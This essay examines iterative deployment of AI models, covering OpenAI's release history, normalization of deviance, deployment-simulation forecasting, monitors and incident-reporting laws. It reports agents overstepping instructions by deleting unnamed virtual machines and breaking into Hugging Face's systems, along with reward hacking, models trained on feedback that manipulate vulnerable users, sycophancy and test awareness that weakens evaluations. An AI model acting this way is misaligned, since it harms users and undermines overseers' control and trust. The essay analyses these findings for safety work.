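# Iterative deployment of AI models: learning from failure or growing used to it

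## What iterative deployment is and what its critics fear

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI models and using what the developer learns from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted it as a principle. Developers who follow this practice expect to release some models with faults that testing missed, and many of those faults do little harm. This raises the question of whether a developer becomes more or less careful after a released model misbehaves and little harm follows.

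OpenAI argues that iterative deployment makes a developer more careful, because use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. The study of accidents suggests a less hopeful answer, that an organization that meets the same fault many times without a bad result may stop treating it as a fault. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether a series of failures that do little harm will make the developer more or less careful with its next release.

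Iterative deployment is related to staged release and internal deployment. In a staged release, a developer gives one model to larger and larger groups, deciding before each step whether to proceed. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use a model, whether or not it is later released to the public. A company can do both without applying any lessons from them to its next model, in which case it is not practicing iterative deployment.

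### From GPT-2 to the API

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text, in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). The company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one because it feared that people would use the large version to write fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May, OpenAI revised its stance and adopted the term "staged release" for its new plan to publish the rest in steps, as MIT Technology Review reported that summer.

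The steps were steps of size. The February version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on November 5, the date of the report by Synced (2019). (In current usage the model stays the same at each step and the group of users grows.)

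OpenAI collected evidence between releases. Four research organizations studied the models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the August version, could still change the plan for the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of generated text. The full model got 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could train the model further to produce propaganda. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that the company could not be aware of all threats. The lack of strong evidence is informative only to the extent that someone looked for misuse.

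With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the model on its own computers and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2024) gave two of its reasons in a comment to the US government on open models. Sales would help pay for research, and a company that controls access can restrict it when people misuse the model. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are on other people's machines. The API therefore let OpenAI correct mistakes after release, which it could not do after the final step of the GPT-2 release.

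OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from the first two years. Its staff had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but the hundreds of actors they stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. Staff had also capped the length of generated text because they thought influence operations needed long articles. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. This is good evidence that use can correct mistaken beliefs about risk. However, it is the company's own account and gives no misuse rates, so an outsider cannot tell from it how far misuse fell.

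By 2023 OpenAI was applying the argument to society as well as to itself. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, proposed deploying weaker systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, so as to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would let people and governments adapt while the stakes were low. It also said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, and that safety had to progress faster relative to capability than it had so far. Two months later, *Our approach to AI safety* said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The doctrine still included testing before release, and OpenAI reported spending more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it.

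### The continuous-world argument

In March 2025, OpenAI gave the doctrine a theoretical basis in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until, at one moment, they become able to change the world. All developers can do beforehand is practice for that moment by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". In a continuous world, the first AGI is one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second, and concluded that deployment helps safety in a continuous world.

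The company described insights from earlier models and training methods as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also named fallbacks for models whose risks become unacceptable, such as testing them in secure settings or releasing them only to trusted users.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He added that some of OpenAI's systems may differ significantly from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that even a gradual rollout may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully mitigated them.

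In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supported iterative deployment for the models of the time but disputed the premise that AI progress comes without jumps. He thought several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, were plausibly jumps, and he expected the most important ones were still to come, including some at which existing safety methods would stop working. He thought iterative deployment could be great only if the developer also used it to work out when to stop.

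OpenAI has since applied the same reasoning to internal deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by OpenAI's own staff had exposed failures that its tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. It presented this as support for iterative deployment, while warning that missed failures "may carry greater consequences" as tasks grow longer and more complex. Later that year, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow with capability. A model's failures may therefore be serious even if it is used only inside the company.

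### Brundage's objection and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2022 lessons and later OpenAI's head of policy research, had left the company by March 2025. He praised most of the new post but objected to its use of GPT-2 as an example of the old view that AGI would arrive suddenly. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution was based on a belief in AGI's sudden arrival.

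OpenAI's own documents largely support him. The company's stated reasons in 2019 were spam, impersonation and fake news, which are dangers of a particular tool. In its August follow-up, it made the next step depend on what partners and users found. In its 2024 comment, it placed GPT-2 at the start of the history that led it to iterative deployment. However, OpenAI first decided, in February 2019, to withhold the model, and the staged plan came three months later.

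Brundage also distinguished between judging a precaution before the outcome and judging it afterwards. The version of OpenAI's post that thezvi quoted called the old caution "disproportionate", where the page now has "outsized". Brundage asked what evidence showed this "ex ante", on the information available in 2019. In remarks quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he granted that a full release would probably have been fine, but denied that this made it responsible at the time.

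Caution can also go wrong. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, a rival developer, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared forecasts of AI risk to bets on a market, where a trader can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Such errors in timing become a big problem, he wrote, when people use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

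The dispute over 2019 matters because it is about the burden of proof, which determines what a developer does when the evidence is thin. Under one rule, the developer needs evidence of safety before releasing a system. It might supply this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the opposite rule, the developer goes ahead unless there is evidence of danger. Brundage feared that OpenAI was moving toward the second rule, under which concerns count as alarmist and only "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" justifies acting on them. OpenAI's post contains no such rule, and it commits the company to start mitigation before risks fully materialize. Brundage was inferring an attitude from the way the company told its history. His inference may be wrong, but the danger he describes is real. If only visible harm counts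 as evidence, a developer can cite every harmless failure as a reason to go ahead with the next release.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this danger in a different setting in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to see departures from its own safety expectations as normal because they have had no bad outcome. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) attributes to her a definition that emphasizes that the process is gradual and depends on repetition "without catastrophic results".

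Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers had found unexpected erosion of these seals after earlier flights. According to Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced the engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. Each safe return strengthened the belief that erosion did not threaten the flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. In the hours before the last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and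 Challenger lifted off at 36°F.

Vaughan had expected to find managers who broke the rules, but she found that NASA had followed its procedures, known about the erosion and worked on it after every flight. This makes her study awkward for defenders of iterative deployment, because NASA's cycle of flying, inspecting, repairing and flying again resembles releasing a model, observing it, correcting it and releasing the next. Investigating each failure did not protect NASA, because during the investigations it also changed how much damage it considered acceptable. The case shows that normalization can happen inside a feedback loop, but establishing whether it has happened at any AI company would require evidence from that company.

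### Failures, repairs and exposure

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, deletes a file that its user told it to leave alone, and the user restores the file within a minute. This is a minor failure, unwanted behavior that does little or no lasting harm. If the agent instead deletes a hospital's patient records, and a technician happens to have copied them that morning, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't because of luck or a last safeguard. A company that logs only damage would record the two events as equal and count its near misses as proof that failures do little harm.

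The developer might respond by blocking the delete command in protected folders. This is a patch, which stops one observed failure without removing its cause. The agent can still overwrite the file or move it. A root-cause repair removes the cause, so it also prevents related failures. Here the cause might be training that rewarded the agent for finishing tasks even against an explicit instruction. Vaughan's account of NASA in Astronomy shows why the difference matters. Engineers fixed one O-ring problem, fixed another when it arose, and in time came to accept the failure as routine.

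To know whether a repair has worked, the developer also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, measured in messages, sessions or agent hours. If an agent wrongly deletes ten files in 1,000 hours and later twenty in 10,000 hours, the number of lost files has doubled, but the rate has fallen from one per 100 hours to one per 500. The recurrence rate is how often a kind of failure returns after its repair, per unit of exposure.

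The example also separates two questions that people arguing over iterative deployment tend to treat as one. The first is whether the organization learns, so that its staff understand failures better and make them rarer for a given amount of use. The second is whether total risk falls, counting all use of all the company's models and the harm each failure could do. The developer in the example has learned, yet its users have lost more files than before. If the newer agent also works on more valuable systems, each loss does more harm, and total risk can rise while the failure rate keeps falling. The lessons OpenAI reported from the API concern learning. They cannot establish that its 2023 condition, that safety should gain on capability, has been met, because that condition concerns total risk.

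## How developers turn failures in use into safeguards

Learning from failures in use takes six steps. People must use the model in situations where it can fail, and someone must notice the failure, find its cause and fix it. The developer then needs a test that would catch the failure if it returned, and the result of that test must be able to change the decision on the next release. If any step fails, the developer may keep collecting data about failures without getting better at preventing them.

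### From a failure to the next release

Developers control exposure by choosing who gets access. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it first released GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a series trained to follow users' intentions, in private betas, with reviews of what customers planned to build and limits on how much they could generate. Keeping the group of users small limits the harm a failure can do, but it also makes failures that depend on unusual users or requests harder to find. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before the model's release. Partners like these are unlikely to try the uses that surprised OpenAI in GPT-3's first two years, such as writing spam for dubious medical products.

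Detection depends on whether people recognize a failure and whether programs are set up to find it. One of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users flagged an error, so it covers only errors that users noticed. For coding agents, the company uses a monitor, a second model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and rates any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Staff mainly review ratings of 3 and 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled as level 3, the monitor gave that rating or a higher one 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then simulated an unforeseen kind of failure by deleting its description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of level-3 cases at 2 or above but fewer than half at 3, so most serious failures of a new kind would have fallen below the level that staff mainly reviewed. OpenAI said it was developing further checks to bring unusual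 lower-rated cases to people's attention.

Diagnosis is harder, because a record of what a model did rarely shows why. OpenAI capped text length for GPT-3 based on a wrong theory of how influence operations would use it. For GPT-5.5, staff grouped the monitor's flags by the user's situation and the agent's action. The groups covered 86.4% of the flags, and staff linked much of the increase in misbehavior to particular habits, such as treating existing work as the agent's own. However, this grouping only describes the behavior more precisely and doesn't explain why it happens.

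The right safeguard can depend on what caused the failure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which a user had authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a remote server). The agent couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence contributed to such failures. If so, blocking the agent from deleting machines the user hadn't named would solve only part of the problem, since a persistent agent could overstep its instructions in many other ways.

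In its 2022 account, OpenAI admitted that it had not filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it might have, because it had seen the model as an internal research artifact and not as a product. To fix the problem closer to its cause, it later built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect material such as hate speech, and used them to clean the data for later models.

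OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a direct comparison between two kinds of repair, written instructions and changes in training. OpenAI tested its agents in realistic office software on tasks designed to elicit mistakes such as unauthorized purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases. Written instructions on when to ask the user for approval cut this to 8.0%, but the tendency remained when the instructions were missing. The newer Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of cases without the instructions and 3.0% with them. This suggests that something in Astra's training changed the tendency itself, although the comparison cannot show what.

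To check whether a repair works, developers need a test that reflects real use. In 2022, OpenAI found that academic tests often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some used multiple-choice questions, although real users ask for free text, and others measured a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations. The company has since built tests from difficult real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It can use these to check whether an old failure has returned, but they become less useful as models improve, and OpenAI has dropped several sets because recent models scored almost perfectly. Because the tests consist of hard cases, their error rates also do not show how common a failure will be in ordinary use. Models may also behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced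 the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend.

Developers learn little from even a good test if no result could stop a release. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 when used as a coding agent, though nearly always in minor ways, and released it. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called this "backsliding". He allowed that the new model's readiness to act might explain the result, but thought that OpenAI should then have corrected for that readiness, since it was OpenAI's own test.

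The change was more serious with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI forecast that the model would take more level-3 actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. It released the model and described the absolute rates as low. Both releases may have been sensible, because a small increase in a rare failure can be worth accepting. But OpenAI's account of these forecasts does not include a rate that would have stopped the release, and without one a developer can call each new rate low. For Astra, the company added alignment tests that could block even internal use.

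### Deployment Simulation

The strongest evidence that this process can work comes from a method OpenAI published in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked whether conversations with an old model could predict how often a new one would misbehave. If they could, a developer could find a model's faults before releasing it.

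The method begins with a random sample of recent conversations, from which software has removed identifying details. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate model write a new reply in place of the old model's. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. Another model, working from fixed instructions, then labels each reply for the kinds already known. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate for that misbehavior. If the company releases the candidate, the researchers apply the same labels to its real conversations and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

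The researchers tested this on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and nine concerned dishonest or otherwise misaligned conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

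The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which are built from difficult conversations and cover nine of the content categories. Over three launches, 13 of the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing tests correctly predicted 7.

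That gap is partly due to extremist content, which accounted for three of the older tests' six misses. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the tests predicted no change. Without it, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older tests 7 out of 10. The simulation's ability to detect changes that the older tests could not is a real advantage, but the comparison rests on few cases, and the researchers made most of these forecasts in hindsight, for models already in use.

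Forecasting the rate itself is more demanding. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research. If a failure really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The largest errors were far worse. Five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies, show the range:

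| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was almost exact, even though the failure became three times as common. In the last two rows, the method predicted that the failures would become less common than in the previous model, but they became about three times as common. The method underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on it in its present form.

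The researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed little. This pattern is useful because large changes matter more when deciding whether to release a model, but the researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall.

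The researchers registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, so that nobody could later adjust them to fit the outcomes. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The original predictions did not reliably beat those based on difficult conversations or a forecast of no change. The revised ones clearly beat the difficult conversations (p = 0.006), but not the forecast of no change. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the difficult conversations seem less predictive than they were. The correction reduced the simulation's advantage (p = 0.047), and the researchers do not present this final result as confirmed.

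Calculator hacking is also the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in these ChatGPT deployments. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their audit found the behavior, so OpenAI would have known about it before release if it had run the audit then. But this is only one case, the failure was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. The behavior became more common again between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so developers need to keep measuring how often a failure occurs after they discover it. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

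The simulation looked much less like a test than traditional evaluations did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations came from evaluations, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. On this measure, a model that behaves well in the simulation is less likely to be doing so because it recognizes a test.

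This is the clearest evidence so far that data from deployment improve prediction, because the researchers made numerical forecasts, checked them against what happened and compared them with rival methods. To measure what recent data add, they replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error for the same three models rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Conversations two or three years old were therefore less useful for forecasting than recent ones, but still had some value. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and the real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

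However, developers can learn little from this method about rare and severe failures. OpenAI puts its lower limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, because of the size of the sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Even if a sample of a million replies contains no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages would produce 3,000 failures, which may be tolerable if they are rude replies but not if they are help with a weapon.

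The method can rule out a new kind of failure only if it would be more common still. With the roughly 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the researchers could exclude only new kinds that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming their audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. Larger samples would help, as would selecting risky conversations and correcting for that selection afterwards. Neither would reveal a danger that arises only when a new model can do something that no user asked for in the old conversations.

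OpenAI has also had trouble with the last step, checking the forecast. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but then changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates, as it acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card. It promised to prioritize making such checks possible in future. If a company changes its methods with every model, even for good reason, nobody can tell whether its predictions are getting better.

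### User reactions as a hidden reward

Data from use can also teach a model the wrong lesson. People keep and share the replies they like, and some of what they share ends up on the web, where developers collect text to train the next model. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, showed that this selection acts as a reward that nobody designed. (They use "iterative deployment" in a narrower sense, for repeated rounds of release and training on the outputs that users kept.)

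The proof compares reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the answers that users keep. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and changes its parameters so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. In a basic version called REINFORCE, an answer y to a prompt x changes the parameters in proportion to R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x). Here R is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. If R is 1 for every answer that users keep and 0 for every answer they discard, the discarded answers have no effect on the parameters, and the kept ones have the same effect as in ordinary training. The two methods therefore push the model in the same direction, even though a developer who trains only on kept answers never wrote down a reward.

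The experiments show that the effect can be strong. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, a thousand puzzles in each of three areas of planning, such as stacking blocks in a given order. A program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the model solved roughly three times as many puzzles in two areas and five times as many in the third. The hidden reward was harmless here because the program kept only correct plans. Real users don't apply that standard, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that users' preferences could work against a model's safety training and that the bias could build up over several generations. This warning follows from the mathematics, and they did not test it on real users.

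Before working on Deployment Simulation, Williams and Carroll trained models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating everyone else properly. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what such training can produce, but not how often it happens in products. In a related case in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

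A developer may easily miss this kind of failure because a user who is pleased with a harmful reply does not report it, and training on that user's approval makes the behavior more likely in the next model. An average satisfaction score would hardly move if the model mistreated one user in fifty, and it might even rise. Deployment Simulation is less exposed to this problem because it uses fixed definitions of failure, whatever the user thought of the reply. This suggests that a developer should keep the data it uses to measure harm separate from the user reactions it uses for training.

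### What closed testing and internal use can teach

Deployment Simulation also weakens one argument for releasing imperfect models early, which is that a model must be released to reveal its faults. The method tests a candidate model on conversations from an older model already in use, without exposing the public to the candidate. The results still support the claim that a developer learns from having some model in use. The simulation does not capture how people change their behavior when a model gains new abilities, and each simulated conversation ends after a single reply. The researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns in early trials, but they did not claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

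Internal use can supply some of what is missing, especially for agents. OpenAI's staff use coding agents heavily, and Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 of their sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast GPT-5.5's behavior. An unreleased agent acting on live systems might do the damage they were trying to predict, so a third model imitated the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code from the time of the session. Simulated sessions fooled a judge 11.6% of the time without such aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge was guessing.

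Later monitoring of staff use of GPT-5.6 Sol found roughly the increase in serious misbehavior that the simulation had predicted, which is some evidence that the approach works for agents. Internal use can also lead to safeguards for the public. OpenAI says it based the monitoring system it released with Astra on the one it had built for its own staff. A limited group of staff was likewise the first to see the failures of the long-running model of 2026.

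Astra's results show that this evidence can be harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. On 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's staff, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies at level 3 or above, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much awareness in its own tests of Astra that it did not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way.

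A company's staff are also a poor sample of the public. They mostly write code, they know what the model is, and they have little reason to produce spam or rely on a chatbot for emotional support. OpenAI treats its internal forecasts as a signal about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Closed testing is most likely to miss misuse by strangers and harm to vulnerable people, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that a developer will not foresee all of these problems.

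Closed testing is better than deployment for studying rare and severe failures, because a tester can create the dangerous situation on purpose. OpenAI designed one such test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to be closed. It gave its models some of the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. At its highest reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. The test also does not show how often models encounter such shortcuts in ordinary work.

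## How society learns from imperfect releases, or gets used to them

Closed tests and internal use can teach a developer about its model but give the public no experience of it. OpenAI's second argument for iterative deployment is that society needs this experience, because people, firms and lawmakers cope better with a series of small changes than with one large one. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would also leave time to put regulation in place. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told TIME that year that "society is capable of adapting". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society needs to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, and that this takes time.

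Suppose a school first encounters a chatbot that writes passable essays. The school can change its homework, see what works, and have some practice by the time agents can complete a whole course. If the agents came first, the school would have to rethink its teaching and exams all at once. The argument holds only if the school has enough time to respond between one model and the next.

OpenAI has acknowledged a limit to this argument. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described two schools of thought. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology" that spreads slowly enough for society to adapt, and that ordinary policy will work. The second holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen. OpenAI thought the first view fitted the AI of the time, but accepted that in the second case society might be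 unable to adapt in the "normal way" and typical regulation might not do much. Another OpenAI post, which calls for "extreme caution", includes its author's concern that "no one is prepared" for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly. If that is right, years of gradual release have not yet produced the preparation that the argument predicts.

### Users, researchers and defenders

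According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% use AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Users may have learned this caution from AI's mistakes, or they may have been cautious before they tried it.

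The evidence that people revise their beliefs as AI improves is slightly better. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compared answers from 2023 and 2026. The share of Americans who said AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the change was toward the view that AI does these things about as well as people. The adaptation argument predicts this change, although news coverage could have had the same effect as using AI.

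Experience with one kind of AI may also teach little about another. In its 2025 recommendations, OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense", because most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Learning to check a chatbot's facts, for example, does not teach someone what an agent might do with the password to a company's servers.

It is easier to show that a release caused the learning when the learning came from independent research. Corrêa and colleagues could demonstrate their hidden reward on Qwen3 4B because the model's developer had published its parameters. Outsiders could not have run that experiment through a chat window. However, a developer cannot take back published parameters, and a published warning protects people only if developers act on it.

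People who secure software and other systems can use a capable model to find and repair flaws if they get it before attackers do. Altman wrote that as models become better at hacking, "we need to rapidly use these models" to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to OpenAI's account in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Defenders with early access to similar models would have a chance of finding such a vulnerability first.

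Early access to a model helps only the defenders that can act on it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* notes that many large companies can spend heavily on securing their systems, while less wealthy organizations will find it much harder to adopt AI defenses. Giving defenders early access is also an argument for a restricted release, since the public gains nothing from receiving the model on the same day.

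### Incident-reporting laws

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious failures. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Later that year, California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

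California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

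In the law's first prominent test, California said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The threshold covers unauthorized access to a model's parameters, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model to subvert its developer's safety controls. It does not list a break-in at another company. An analysis for the California Legislature describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state that counts only such severe events can overlook near misses that should serve as warnings, as can a company that logs only damage.

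OpenAI asked for a stronger law the following month. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal describes the Hugging Face attack so closely that the attack almost certainly prompted it. In November, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

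This is the clearest recent case of a failure leading to proposals for new rules, but it gives little support to early release. Lawmakers learned from an accident during an internal evaluation, not from public use. SB 53 predates the attack. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that some of the risks had been hypothetical and became documented concerns only in the year after the law passed. Earlier releases may have persuaded legislators to act, but the order of events alone cannot show that they did.

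The EU's rules did cover the attack. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, and Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, one aim of reporting under the Act is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns, but a definition based on harm that has already occurred fits that aim poorly.

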